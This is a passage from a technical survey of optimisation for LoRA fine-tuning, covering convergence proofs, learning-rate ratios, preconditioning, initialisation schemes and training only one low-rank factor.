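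### When the gradients are noisy

In practice each gradient comes from a small batch of examples, a case that Mu and Klabjan left open. Analyses usually assume that the batch gradient equals G on average and has variance at most σ². In LoRA, the gradient noise for one factor is multiplied by the other factor, V, so its variance can reach σ²‖V‖². Large factors therefore increase gradient noise as well as curvature.

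Wang and colleagues show with a one-number example that finite variance is not enough for plain stochastic descent. The loss for one sample is ½w² + ξw, where w = ba and ξ is random with mean 0, variance 1 and density 3/(2(1 + |ξ|)⁴). Averaged over ξ, the loss is ½w². Both factors start at 1 and remain equal, so one can write x for both:

x_{t+1} = x_t·(1 − η_t(x_t² + ξ_t)).

The loss is ½x⁴, so its expected value after a step depends on the average of ξ⁴, which is infinite because the density of ξ falls off too slowly. The expected loss is therefore infinite after the first step, and so is the expected gradient norm, which is √2 times the average of |x|³. This holds for every rule that chooses a positive η_t before drawing ξ_t, so a smaller learning rate does not help. Stochastic descent on w itself would keep the expected loss finite after a step, because that loss contains ξ² rather than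 ξ⁴, and the average of ξ² is 1.

The general inequality for J has the same weakness, because its cubic and quartic terms depend on the third and fourth powers of the noise, and a finite variance bounds only the expected square. Mu and Klabjan had already identified the fourth power as the main obstacle.

However, the expected loss can be infinite even when the loss falls in most runs. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes x from 1 to 0.9 − 0.1ξ. The median loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, and the loss rises in only about 6% of runs. It jumps above 8 in roughly one run in 3,000, and even rarer, larger jumps make the average infinite. The example does not show that most runs diverge, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a failure to converge.

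The example also depends on unbounded noise. A finite training set has only finitely many possible batches, so the expected loss stays finite at every step, though it may be very large. The example does not apply to a rule that shortens the step when the current batch gradient is large, because that rule sets the learning rate after seeing the batch.

### Steps of fixed length

Wang and colleagues build their first method on this last idea. LoRA-NSGDM keeps a running average M of the factor gradients and moves a fixed distance γ along it:

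M_t = (1 − β)M_{t−1} + β·(batch gradient at V_t),
V_{t+1} = V_t − γ·M_t/‖M_t‖.

Both factors share one normalisation, so the averaged gradients still determine the relative size of their steps. A single extreme batch can no longer move the factors far, and averaging reduces the noise that grows with ‖V‖.

The fixed step length also limits how far the factors can move. For a run of T steps, the theorem uses γ = T^(−7/8) and β = T^(−1/2), so the norm can increase by at most Tγ = T^(1/8). Within that region, J has a smoothness constant of order T^(1/4). The starting gap, the drift of the gradient between steps and the remaining noise each contribute a term of order T^(−1/8) to the average expected gradient norm. Reducing that average to ε therefore takes O(ε⁻⁸) batch gradients.

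The second method, LoRA-STORM, also assumes mean-square smoothness, which means that the root-mean-square change in a single-sample gradient is at most proportional to the distance moved. It computes each batch's gradient at both the current and the previous factors and uses the difference to update its running average. This lowers the number of gradient evaluations to O(ε⁻⁶). Comparable methods need O(ε⁻³) when the loss is smooth in the trained parameters, so the product form doubles the exponent in these proofs.

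| Method | Assumptions besides smoothness and a lower bound | Gradient evaluations to reach norm ε | At ε = 0.1, all constants 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint descent (Mu and Klabjan) | Factors stay bounded | O(ε⁻²) | 100 |
| Joint descent (Mu and Klabjan) | None | exp(O(ε⁻²)) | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Joint descent (Wang and colleagues) | None | O(ε⁻⁴) | 10⁴ |
| LoRA-NSGDM (Wang and colleagues) | Unbiased noise of finite variance | O(ε⁻⁸) | 10⁸ |
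| LoRA-STORM (Wang and colleagues) | The same, and mean-square smoothness | O(ε⁻⁶) | 10⁶ |

Wang and colleagues repeated Mu and Klabjan's three experiments with the new methods. LoRA-NSGDM lowered the training loss faster than the adaptive rules in the logistic regression and on ResNet-18, where it was also steadier. LoRA-STORM reached the lowest average loss at the end of the 60-epoch logistic regression, but it computes two gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues did not try it on the larger models. On TinyLlama, LoRA-NSGDM did clearly better than the other methods when the initial A was small, but the methods performed similarly when it was large.

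The comparison somewhat favours LoRA-NSGDM, because Wang and colleagues tried 25 settings of it for each task but used Mu and Klabjan's published coefficients for most of the older rules. They report training and validation loss but no test results, and they do not compare against Adam.

The settings that worked best were also far from those in the theorems. In the logistic regression of 5,280 steps, the theorem's γ would be about 0.00055, but the tuned value was 0.1. For TinyLlama with a large initialisation, ‖V₀‖ was 75, so Mu and Klabjan's theorem allows a learning rate of at most 0.00003. The tuned rule's target for the first step was 0.1, more than 3,000 times as much. These experiments support the general advice to take the size of the factors and gradients into account, but they do not test the guarantees.

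### What a small factor gradient leaves open

All of these rates concern the gradient of J. The deterministic results bound it at the best point of the run, which need not be the last, and the stochastic results bound it at a point picked at random from the run. Convergence in this sense leads only to a stationary point, which could be a saddle, such as the origin, or a poor minimum.

The same gradient tolerance can also allow different errors for factor pairs with the same product. In the one-number model, the gradient norm is the error |ba − 1| times √(a² + b²). A norm of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 0.07 near (1, 1), but only 0.01 near (0.1, 10). Near the origin, the norm is small even though the error is almost 1. A proof that the factor gradients vanish is therefore weaker than a proof that G vanishes, which the same theorems would give for full fine-tuning.

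### Convex losses and starts near a solution

Stronger results exist when the loss is convex in the full weight, meaning that it never curves downwards. Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, also requires the gradient to be smooth and bounded, and the minimisers to form a bounded set apart from directions that do not affect the loss. The paper proves that joint descent from any finite starting point then keeps the factors bounded and makes the loss converge, provided the fixed learning rate is below a threshold that depends only on the loss. Reaching a gradient norm of ε takes at most O(ε⁻²) steps. The assumption made in the older proofs therefore follows from these conditions.

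Gan's proof tracks the imbalance between the factors, which is b² − a² in the one-number model. With matrices, the corresponding quantity can grow, so Gan adds correction terms chosen so that the total falls by at least η²/4 times the squared gradient norm at each step. The loss may still rise or oscillate.

The limit on the gradient is essential. The squared loss of the toy problem violates it, and gradient descent on that loss diverges from distant starting points at any fixed learning rate. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier satisfies all the conditions if it has a finite minimum. The logistic regression whose factors kept growing may have had no such minimum, in which case the theorem does not apply to it.

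Three limits matter for LoRA. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. The number of steps in the bound grows with the initial imbalance between the factors, which is as large as their size permits when B = 0. The factors also need not converge even when the loss does. Gan constructs a strictly convex loss for which they circle forever among points with zero gradient.

Some proofs give a linear rate, in which the error shrinks by a constant proportion at every step, but they need a favourable start. *LoRA-One* (2025) proves such a rate for factors that start from the main singular directions of the first full gradient. Wang and colleagues note that the result also needs assumptions on the data and on the change between tasks, and that it covers only rescaled gradients for a nonlinear model. *Convexity in Disguise* (2026) cites a linear rate for plain joint descent when recovering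 a low-rank matrix from noiseless measurements, again from a suitable start. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) shows that, in the last phase of training with a regression loss, the speed depends on the condition number at the factors' limit, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest relevant curvature. Equivalent minima can have different condition numbers, so the split into factors affects the speed until the end of training.

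### The missing proof for Adam

Most people train LoRA with Adam, but none of the rates above applies to Adam. In *LoRA-TSD*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out that Adam updates A and B as independent blocks, although the model depends on their product. They prove convergence for two methods that correct for this, LoRA-Pro and their own LoRA-TSD without momentum. Yen and colleagues also analyse the convergence of an adaptive optimiser they designed.

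Other results come closer to Adam but change the problem. *Retraction-Free Optimization over the Stiefel Manifold for the LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with a constraint that gives the columns of B unit length. The constraint removes much of the freedom to rescale the factors, and so avoids much of the difficulty of ordinary LoRA.

*First-Order Optimization Methods with Generalized Smoothness for Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Bidanets and Stonyakin, 2026) proves convergence rates for a safeguarded Adam, which follows Adam's direction only if it points sufficiently downhill and otherwise takes a normalised gradient step. The method needs O(ε⁻²) steps when gradients are small. The theorem covers a product XXᵀ and a quadratic loss that curves upwards in every symmetric direction. LoRA can be written in the form VVᵀ by stacking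 its factors into V, but the theorem still does not apply, because the loss does not depend on the blocks BBᵀ and AᵀA and is therefore flat in those directions.

*Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) analyses Adam on LoRA, but it assumes that the iterates converge to a stationary point, which a convergence proof would have to establish.

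## The case for separate learning rates and corrected gradients

Ordinary LoRA training updates A and B together, using the same learning rate and their raw gradients, although only A starts with nonzero entries and each factor's gradient depends on the size of the other. Several methods still update both factors together but correct this imbalance with separate learning rates or corrected gradients. Researchers report consistent gains from these methods over ordinary LoRA, but most of the gains shrink to a point or two, or vanish, when ordinary LoRA is tuned just as carefully.

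### A higher learning rate for B

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, argue from the width n of a network, the length of the vectors that pass between its layers. Their simplest model has n inputs, one output and rank 1. Its output is f = (w₀ + b·aᵀ)x, where the vector a stands for A and the number b for B. With the loss ½(f − y)² and the error e = f − y, one joint step changes the output by

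−η_A·b²‖x‖²·e − η_B·(a·x)²·e + η_A·η_B·b(a·x)‖x‖²·e².

The first term comes from training a and the second from training b. If the entries of x stay the same size as the network widens, ‖x‖² grows in proportion to n. The product a·x does not grow, because the entries of a start with variance 1/n. A wide network's output is therefore far more sensitive to a step in a than to a step in b.

Hayou and colleagues call training efficient if the output and both contributions neither vanish nor explode as n grows. No shared learning rate achieves this in the model. The two contributions balance only if the shared rate is of order 1/√n, but then b reaches only order 1/√n in the first step, and the output remains of that order for any fixed number of steps. If η_B is of constant order and η_A is of order 1/n, b reaches constant order in the first step and both contributions remain of constant order.

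The fixed number of steps matters because, at realistic widths, the shared rate in this model falls behind only briefly. For example, with n = 4096, ‖x‖² = 4096, a·x = 1, w₀ = 0, a target of 1 and a shared learning rate of 1/64, the output is 0.016 after the first step and 0.72 after the fourth.

Hayou and colleagues derive the same ratio of order n for general networks trained with Adam. Their derivation, at what they call a physics level of rigour, assumes one training example, one trained module and a fixed rank. Their definition of efficiency also requires the intermediate values Ax to stay bounded. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that without this requirement, a shared rate of order 1/√n keeps both contributions constant at a fixed rank, while Ax grows like √n. The case against equal rates under Adam therefore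 depends partly on a convention about how to split the product into factors.

The theory does not give the constant in the ratio, so LoRA+ sets η_B = λη_A with a fixed λ and tunes only η_A. The usual recommendation, λ = 16, comes from tests on the language model RoBERTa-base in which B started random and A started at zero. Hayou and colleagues found that 4 to 8 worked best with the standard start, where A is random and B is zero, and that 2 to 4 worked best for Llama models. A ratio proportional to width would have been larger for Llama-7B, which is about five times as wide as RoBERTa-base, although the tasks also differed.

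The paper reports accuracy gains of 1% to 2% and training that is up to twice as fast. When Llama-7B was trained on 100,000 instruction examples, the best pair of learning rates beat the best shared rate by an average of about 1.3 points over two seeds on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On MNLI, an easier task for this model, a shared rate was nearly optimal.

### Four settings that reduce to two

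Anyone training LoRA with Adam at a given rank can choose the scale s, the typical starting size σ of A's entries, and the learning rates η_A and η_B. Thinking Machines Lab points out that only two combinations of these four settings affect training. The reason is that Adam cancels any constant that multiplies all gradients of a factor. (This ignores ε, a small number that Adam adds when it divides by a gradient's recent size.)

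Compare a run with a second one on the same data that multiplies A's starting values and learning rate by p, multiplies B's learning rate by q, and divides s by pq. Suppose that at some step the second run's factors are pA and qB. Its adapted weight is then

W0 + (s/pq)(qB)(pA) = W0 + sBA,

as in the first run, so G is the same too. Its factor gradients are

(s/pq)(qB)ᵀG = (1/p)·sBᵀG for A, and (s/pq)G(pA)ᵀ = (1/q)·sGAᵀ for B.

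Adam cancels the constants 1/p and 1/q. The new learning rates make the steps p and q times as long as in the first run, so the factors are again pA and qB afterwards. At the start this relation holds because B is zero, and so it holds throughout. The numbers p and q are free, which leaves two quantities that matter:

- s·σ·η_B sets the size of the first changes to the weight.
- σ/η_A is roughly the number of steps that A needs to change substantially, because Adam moves each entry by about η_A per step.

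LoRA+ raises the second quantity. If A's entries start at around 1/64 and both learning rates are 0.0002, A needs about 80 steps to change substantially. With λ = 16 and the same η_B, LoRA+ lowers η_A to 0.0000125, and A needs about 1,250 steps. LoRA+ therefore makes A change more slowly, while the first changes to the weight stay the same.

Ordinary LoRA can do the same. Setting p = 1 and q = 1/λ turns LoRA+ into LoRA with equal learning rates and a scale λ times as large. Li, Yang and colleagues prove that the two produce exactly the same weights at every step from the standard initialisation if Adam runs without ε, weight decay or gradient clipping and both factors share one schedule. Under plain gradient descent, which does not cancel the constants, the scale has to be multiplied by √λ instead.

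This greatly weakens the argument against equal learning rates, because that argument holds only if the scale stays fixed as the network widens. Hayou and colleagues kept α fixed while they searched over learning rates, so their gains may show only that α was too small. Thinking Machines Lab, using α = 32, could not improve on equal rates. When B starts random, the equivalence also requires a smaller starting B.

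### Dividing by the size of the other factor

A single ratio can't follow the factors as they grow, nor treat their r directions differently. Zhang and Pilanci (2024), in *Riemannian Preconditioned LoRA for Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*, instead multiply each factor's gradient by the inverse of the other factor's Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between B's columns or between A's rows:

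A ← A − η(BᵀB)⁻¹∇_A ℓ
B ← B − η∇_B ℓ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

For s = 1, the weight then changes by −η(P_B·G + G·P_A) to first order, where P_B projects onto the column space of B and P_A onto the row space of A. A projection depends only on the space, not on the lengths of the vectors that span it, so large factors no longer enlarge the step.

In the one-number model, the gradients for a and b are b(ba − 1) and a(ba − 1). Dividing them by b² and a² leaves (ba − 1)/b and (ba − 1)/a. For the equivalent pair (b/c, ca), the first-order change in the product is

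−η[(b/c)·(ba − 1)/(b/c) + ca·(ba − 1)/(ca)] = −2η(ba − 1),

and c has cancelled. The second-order term, η²(ba − 1)²/(ba), depends only on the product as well. Starting from (1, 1.01) and (0.101, 10) with a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary joint steps took the product from 1.01 to 0.99992 and 0.51. Preconditioned steps take it to 1.00002 in both cases.

At LoRA's usual initialisation, BᵀB is zero and has no inverse, so Zhang and Pilanci add a small δ to its diagonal. Using a small δ can make early steps large. In the one-number model with gradient descent, the step in a is proportional to b/(b² + δ), which equals 500 when b = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

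Adam also undoes much of the correction. In their experiments, Zhang and Pilanci pass the preconditioned gradients to AdamW, which normalises them again, so the change in the product still depends on c. Li, Yang and colleagues accordingly find that this version makes the same change in the product for equivalent factor pairs in no more cases than ordinary Adam does.

Zhang and Pilanci prove that, with preconditioned Adam, one learning rate suits both factors as the width grows. In the proof they apply the preconditioner after Adam's normalisation, but in the experiments they apply it before, because that order worked better.

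They also prove that preconditioned gradient descent converges linearly under strong assumptions. The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network rewritten as a sum of linear models, one for each pattern of active neurons. A low-rank change to the weights must generate the labels without noise. The data must satisfy a restricted isometry property, which here means that each pattern's data matrix preserves the squared size of every low-rank matrix to within 1%, and different patterns must barely interact. The factors must start from a singular value decomposition (SVD) computed from the data, which excludes the standard start. For learning rates η up to 2/3, each step multiplies the largest distance to the solution by at most 1 − η/2, regardless of the data's condition number.

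In experiments, preconditioning gave large gains under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and small gains under AdamW. For 4-bit Mistral 7B with rank 16, it raised the average GLUE score from 71.21 to 80.36 under SGD and from 88.28 to 89.01 under AdamW. For GPT-2 medium with rank 4, where Zhang and Pilanci tuned the learning rate separately for each method, it raised the BLEU score on a text-generation task from 66.6 to 69.2 under SGD and from 68.9 to 69.6 under AdamW.

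### Matching the full gradient

*LoRA-Pro* starts from the step that full fine-tuning would take. It replaces the factor gradients with two matrices X_A and X_B, chosen so that X_B·A + B·X_A is as close as possible to G, and proves that this problem has a closed-form solution. The closest match is

P_B·G + G·P_A − P_B·G·P_A.

The preconditioned step lacks the last term, so it includes the overlap between the two projections twice. In the one-number model, it therefore changes the product by −2η(ba − 1), whereas the closest match changes it by −η(ba − 1), the same as gradient descent on the product itself.

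The result is an algebraic fact about a single step and needs no assumptions about the data. It also shows that at the standard start, where P_B is zero, no correction can bring the step closer to the full gradient G than G·P_A, the projection of G onto a random subspace. He and Fan object that the method requires changes to the optimiser, much more memory for optimiser state and longer training.

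*A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) introduces another preconditioner and proves that the updated weight is closer to that of full fine-tuning with this preconditioner than with an earlier one or none.

### Starting from the full gradient

Another way to avoid the random slice is to choose the starting factors from G. LoRA-GA computes the full gradient once before training and takes its SVD. It builds A from the r leading directions on the input side and B from the next r on the output side, then subtracts their product from the base so that the model's initial outputs stay the same. *LoRA-One* also uses the first gradient, and its linear convergence rate depends on this initialisation.

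He and Fan argue that one gradient carries little information about the rest of training. Their method, LoRA-GA², trains the full weights for 64 steps with a memory-saving optimiser, averages the gradients, restores the weights and takes the SVD of the average. It also gives a higher rank to layers whose gradients matter more for the loss and spread over more directions.

Their theoretical support is an error bound for the loss ½‖W − W*‖², where W* is the best weight. The error of the multi-step average has a noise term that falls with the number of steps N and a drift term of order η²N², while a gradient measured only at W0 has an error of ‖W0 − W*‖². But the gradient of this loss at W0 is exactly W0 − W*, so a single noiseless gradient already contains the whole change that training has to make, and the example does not favour the longer probe.

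He and Fan report gains over the strongest competing variant of 1.03 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.87 on HumanEval, a programming test. Every method in their mathematics comparison used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same 100,000 training examples. In that study, ordinary LoRA scored 70.13 on GSM8K at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 75.51 at 10⁻⁴, so doubling the learning rate added 5.38 points, about five times the GSM8K gain that He and Fan report for their new initialisation.

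### What remains after tuning

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They also tuned LoRA and nine variants separately. Five of the variants change the starting factors (PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, Init[AB] and LoRA-GA), three change the form of the update (DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA), and one changes the optimiser (LoFT).

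Lee and colleagues used four models (Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B) and four kinds of task (commonsense reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following). They tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with four values per factor of ten, and extended the range where needed to find the best value. For selected combinations, they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. They ran all ten methods only on the two smallest models. On the two Llama models they compared five (LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA). For instruction following, they compared only LoRA and DoRA.

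| Model and task | Methods | Rank | Gap between best and worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 128 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 128 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 4 to 256 | up to 1.67 |
| Gemma-3-1B, programming | 5 | 4 to 256 | up to 2.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 128 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, programming | 5 | 128 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 128 | 1.81 |

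Comparing the methods at a single learning rate would have given very different results. On Gemma's mathematics task, with a batch size of 16 and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, PiSSA scored 16.10 and LoRA 11.16. With each at its best settings, PiSSA scored 20.68 and LoRA 20.46. LoRA was still the lowest of the five methods, but it was only 0.52 points behind the best, less than the standard deviation of LoRA's three runs, 0.79.

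Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss at the start of training. On Qwen3, the largest curvature for PiSSA was about 10 times that for LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was 10 times lower. For OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times as large as for LoRA, and the best rate was 18 times lower. These methods start with both factors nonzero, so each factor enlarges the other's gradient from the first step. Ordinary LoRA does equally well with a higher learning rate, although these methods appear to learn better when all use a low one.

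The study's nine methods exclude most of those in this debate, including LoRA+, preconditioning, LoRA-Pro and LoRA-One. Lee and colleagues cite LoRA-One as reporting an improvement of about 2% over LoRA after learning-rate sweeps. In its Llama 2-7B experiments, however, *LoRA-One* tried three learning rates for its own method and took LoRA's scores from an earlier paper.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* compared LoRA+ with LoRA at eight learning rates, and their best GSM8K scores were 75.59 and 75.51, from one seed each. In *Between Gradient and Natural Gradient* (2026), LoRA+ beat tuned LoRA on three of five GLUE tasks with RoBERTa and lost on two. Its largest gain was 2.2 points, on a task where the standard deviations were around 1.5. Given the Adam invariance, we would expect differences this small unless the fixed α was a poor choice.

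*Between Gradient and Natural Gradient* also found little advantage for existing gradient-based initialisations. In one set of five GLUE scores, LoRA-GA and LoRA-One each beat tuned LoRA on only one task. The paper proposes rescaling the gradient before the SVD, and with the best rescaling strength this matched or beat the baselines in 11 of 13 comparisons. The best strength varied with the task and model, and the paper describes the result as an upper bound because it picks the strength for each case after the results are known.

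This objection is weakest against preconditioning. No fixed choice of the four settings reproduces it, because the Gram matrices change during training and mix the r directions. Zhang and Pilanci still found a gain on GPT-2 after tuning each method's learning rate, though it was under one BLEU point with AdamW. They also found preconditioned training less sensitive to the learning rate. With Stable Diffusion, AdamW produced only black images at a high learning rate where the preconditioned version still worked. This lower sensitivity may matter more than the best achievable score to people who can't run a wide search.

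### Learning rates that transfer across ranks

The best learning rate can change with the rank, so comparing ranks at one shared learning rate may give a misleading picture of the effect of rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait from training data that seem unrelated to that trait, which in this case was a preference for cats. At one shared learning rate, the trait was passed on most strongly at medium ranks. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose.

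Chen and colleagues derive how the learning rate should change when both width and rank grow. They replace Adam by steps of fixed size in the direction of each gradient's sign, and again consider one example and one trained module. From the standard start, a step changes the module's output by an amount of order ηsr or η²srn, whichever is larger. Keeping this constant requires

η proportional to 1/√(s·r·n).

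With s = 1, the best learning rate should halve when the rank quadruples. With s proportional to 1/r, as in the original LoRA, it should not depend on the rank. This agrees with experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, in which the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512. Chen and colleagues also found that the best rate was nearly independent of rank with this scaling on Llama-3.2-1B, but training diverged at slightly higher rates.

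If B starts random and A starts at zero, with s = 1, the rule becomes η proportional to 1/n, whatever the rank. Full fine-tuning follows the same rule. The theory matches only the scaling, not the constants, but in tests on language, image and reinforcement-learning tasks, learning rates tuned on LoRA also worked for full fine-tuning. Tuning on LoRA can therefore replace a more resource-intensive search on full fine-tuning.

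The analysis also shows that, from the standard initialisation, the contribution of changes in A relative to that of changes in B shrinks like 1/√r for every usual choice of s. Training A may therefore matter little at high rank, where A acts increasingly like a fixed random projection and most of the learning happens in B.

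## The case for fixing one factor

If A acts almost like a fixed random projection at high rank, one can also leave it at its random start A₀ and train only B. The adapted weight W0 + sBA₀ is then linear in B apart from a constant, so the problem no longer contains a product of two unknowns. If the loss is L-smooth in the full weight, it is also smooth in B, with constant s²L times the square of A₀'s largest singular value. If the loss is convex in the full weight, it is also convex in B. A fixed learning rate is then safe, the usual 1/T rate applies, and in the convex case every stationary point attains the lowest loss possible with this A₀.

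However, the update can use only the r input directions given by A₀, which do not depend on the data. Fixing A makes sense only if this restriction does little harm.

### Why a random A loses less than a random B

Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) argue in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* that A extracts r features from the input and B uses them to produce the output. Suppose every input is a multiple of one vector v, and the output must change along u. If A is fixed to a random row a, it still measures how far the input lies along v, and B can correct the scale by dividing by a·v, so no information is lost. Fixing B to a random column b, however, lets the output change only along b, and no choice of A can produce the part of u perpendicular to b.

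For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues work out both cases exactly. Let Δ be the weight change that fits the task, Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without an update, the excess squared error is Tr(ΔΣΔᵀ). If A is fixed at a matrix Q with orthonormal rows, the best B removes

Tr[ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹QΣΔᵀ]

of this error. If B is fixed at a matrix U with orthonormal columns, the best A removes Tr[UᵀΔΣΔᵀU]. The best B depends on Σ, because it uses correlations between inputs to reconstruct what Q discarded. The best A is simply UᵀΔ, whatever the inputs look like. When the inputs span at most r dimensions, a random Q almost surely loses nothing, whereas a random U removes on average only r/d of the error, or 0.2% at rank 8 with 4096 outputs.

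The asymmetry therefore comes from the inputs. If they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ is a multiple of the identity, and for a square matrix both choices remove the same r/d on average.

Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem that, for large d/r, fixing A is at least as good as fixing B with high probability. They state it for every Δ, but it is false for some. When r is small and the variance is spread over many directions, QΣQᵀ is close to the average variance v̄ times the identity, so fixing A reduces the error by about (r/d)·Tr(ΔΣ²Δᵀ)/v̄. If half the input directions have variance 100, half have variance 1, and Δ uses only the second half, fixing B removes about 50 times as much error as fixing A. The trace inequality in the proof fails in such cases. The conclusion holds when Δ mostly uses directions of above-average variance. This is plausible in fine-tuning, because G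 is a sum of output errors multiplied by inputs and so tends to be larger in directions where the inputs vary strongly.

Their other evidence comes from comparing trained factors of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. Copies of A that began at the same values stayed similar even after training on different tasks. Copies of B became similar when the task was the same, even if A had started differently. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the learning happens in B. But the pattern largely reversed when they started A at zero and B at random values, so much of the similarity reflects which factor started at zero.

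### Accuracy with one trained factor

Zhu and colleagues then compared the options on seven GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large. Training B alone at rank 16 uses about as many parameters as training both factors at rank 8.

| Trained | Start of the random factor | Rank | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Uniform entries in A | 8 | 87.2 |
| A and B | Orthonormal rows in A | 8 | 87.7 |
| B only | Orthonormal rows in A | 8 | 87.4 |
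| B only | Orthonormal rows in A | 16 | 87.5 |
| A only | Orthonormal columns in B | 8 | 85.1 |
| A only | Orthonormal columns in B | 16 | 85.9 |
| A only | Uniform entries in B | 8 | 64.4 |

Training B alone loses almost no performance here. Zhu and colleagues write that at rank 16 it consistently beats ordinary LoRA, but it does so only when LoRA uses the uniform initialisation. With the orthonormal initialisation, LoRA is slightly ahead.

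At rank 8, training A alone scores lower than training B alone mainly because of two tasks, CoLA (58.7 against 67.5) and RTE (77.1 against 82.8). On the other five tasks, the two scores differ by at most 1.2 points. The score of 64.4 must come from a failure in training, probably because the scale of B did not suit the learning rate. Lost output directions can't explain a drop of 20 points, because a matrix with random uniform entries spans much the same kind of random subspace as an orthonormal one.

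Results on other tasks are mixed. On XSum, a summarisation task, BART-large scored 42.91 ROUGE-1 when only B was trained and 42.37 when only A was trained, both at rank 16. Training both factors at rank 8 gave 43.78. Llama-2-7B, trained on Alpaca, scored 46.46 on MMLU with B alone at rank 64, compared with 44.76 for LoRA at rank 32. At rank 32, the reported average was higher for B alone than for A alone, but A alone scored higher in three of the four subject groups.

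The disadvantage of fixing A is much clearer on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. On test images from the location used for training, a vision model reached 95.05% with full fine-tuning, 87.33% with LoRA at rank 8 and 80.48% with only B trained at rank 16.

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) states formally that if the target update lies outside the subspace that A₀ allows, training can never bring the weights closer to the target than the distance between the target and that subspace. For a random A₀, the missing part averages 1 − r/k of the target's squared size, and the first step of ordinary LoRA loses the same share of the gradient. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, all of the missing part contributes to the loss. For a rank-one target b*a*ᵀ with a* of unit length, *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating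 Optimization of LoRA* (2025) derives an excess loss of ‖b*‖²δ², where δ measures the angle between a* and the fixed vector a₀ and is close to 1 for a random a₀ in many dimensions. The inputs to real layers are probably correlated, since training B alone would be unlikely to do so well on GLUE if they were not.

### Redrawing the random factor

A method called Chain of LoRA, which Xia, Qin and Hazan proposed in 2024, trains a module, merges it into the weights and starts again with a new one. Each module has rank r, but their sum can have a much higher rank. Malinovsky and colleagues combine this chain with a fixed factor in their method, RAC-LoRA. With B as the trained factor, each round has three steps:

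1. Draw a new random matrix A_t from a chosen distribution.
2. Start B at zero and train it, with A_t fixed, to reduce ℓ(W_t + sBA_t).
3. Merge the result, so that W_{t+1} = W_t + sB_tA_t.

Their analysis of gradient descent allows one step per round. It chooses the B that minimises the upper bound on the loss given by smoothness, which leads to

W_{t+1} = W_t − ηG_tP_t,

where P_t projects onto the row space of A_t. Each round is thus a full fine-tuning step that uses only the part of the gradient in r random input directions. For η ≤ 1/L, the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖G_tP_t‖². Averaged over the draw of A_t, this is at least (η/2)λ‖G_t‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average projection E[P]. Let Δ₀ be the starting loss minus its lower bound. Summing over T rounds gives

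average of E‖G_t‖² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηλT).

The sampling distribution affects the bound only through λ. A single projection has eigenvalues 0 and 1, so λ is zero if A never changes, and the bound gives no guarantee. λ is also zero if the distribution always misses some input direction. A uniformly random row space gives λ = r/k, which is the largest possible value because the k eigenvalues of E[P] sum to r. At rank 8 with 4096 inputs, the bound then allows for 512 times as many steps as full gradient descent. Malinovsky and colleagues observed the number of steps grow in proportion to k/r in a linear regression with 10 by 10 weights.

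This theorem concerns the full gradient G, unlike the theorems on joint descent. With noisy gradients, the expected squared norm of G falls like 1/√T, so reaching a norm of ε takes O(ε⁻⁴) steps, compared with O(ε⁻⁸) for the factor gradient under LoRA-NSGDM. The rate becomes linear under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ½‖G‖² ≥ μ(ℓ − ℓ*) everywhere for some positive μ, where ℓ* is the lowest loss. Each step with an exact gradient then multiplies the expected excess loss by at most 1 − ημλ. *Toward the First Optimization Framework for Low-Rank Adaptation*, the NeurIPS 2025 workshop version of the paper, claims convergence to the solution of full fine-tuning. The theorem supports this for the loss value under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but guarantees only a small full gradient for a general non-convex loss.

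After many rounds, the total update in RAC-LoRA can have full rank, so the user must store either a changed copy of the weights or every pair of factors. Either way, the user loses the small storage size of an ordinary module and the ability to serve many modules from one base model. RAC-LoRA still saves optimiser memory during training.

*Bernoulli-LoRA* generalises the scheme by choosing the trained factor at random in each round. With probability p it draws B and trains A, and otherwise it draws A and trains B. The rate has the same form, with

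λ = p·λ_B + (1 − p)·λ_A,

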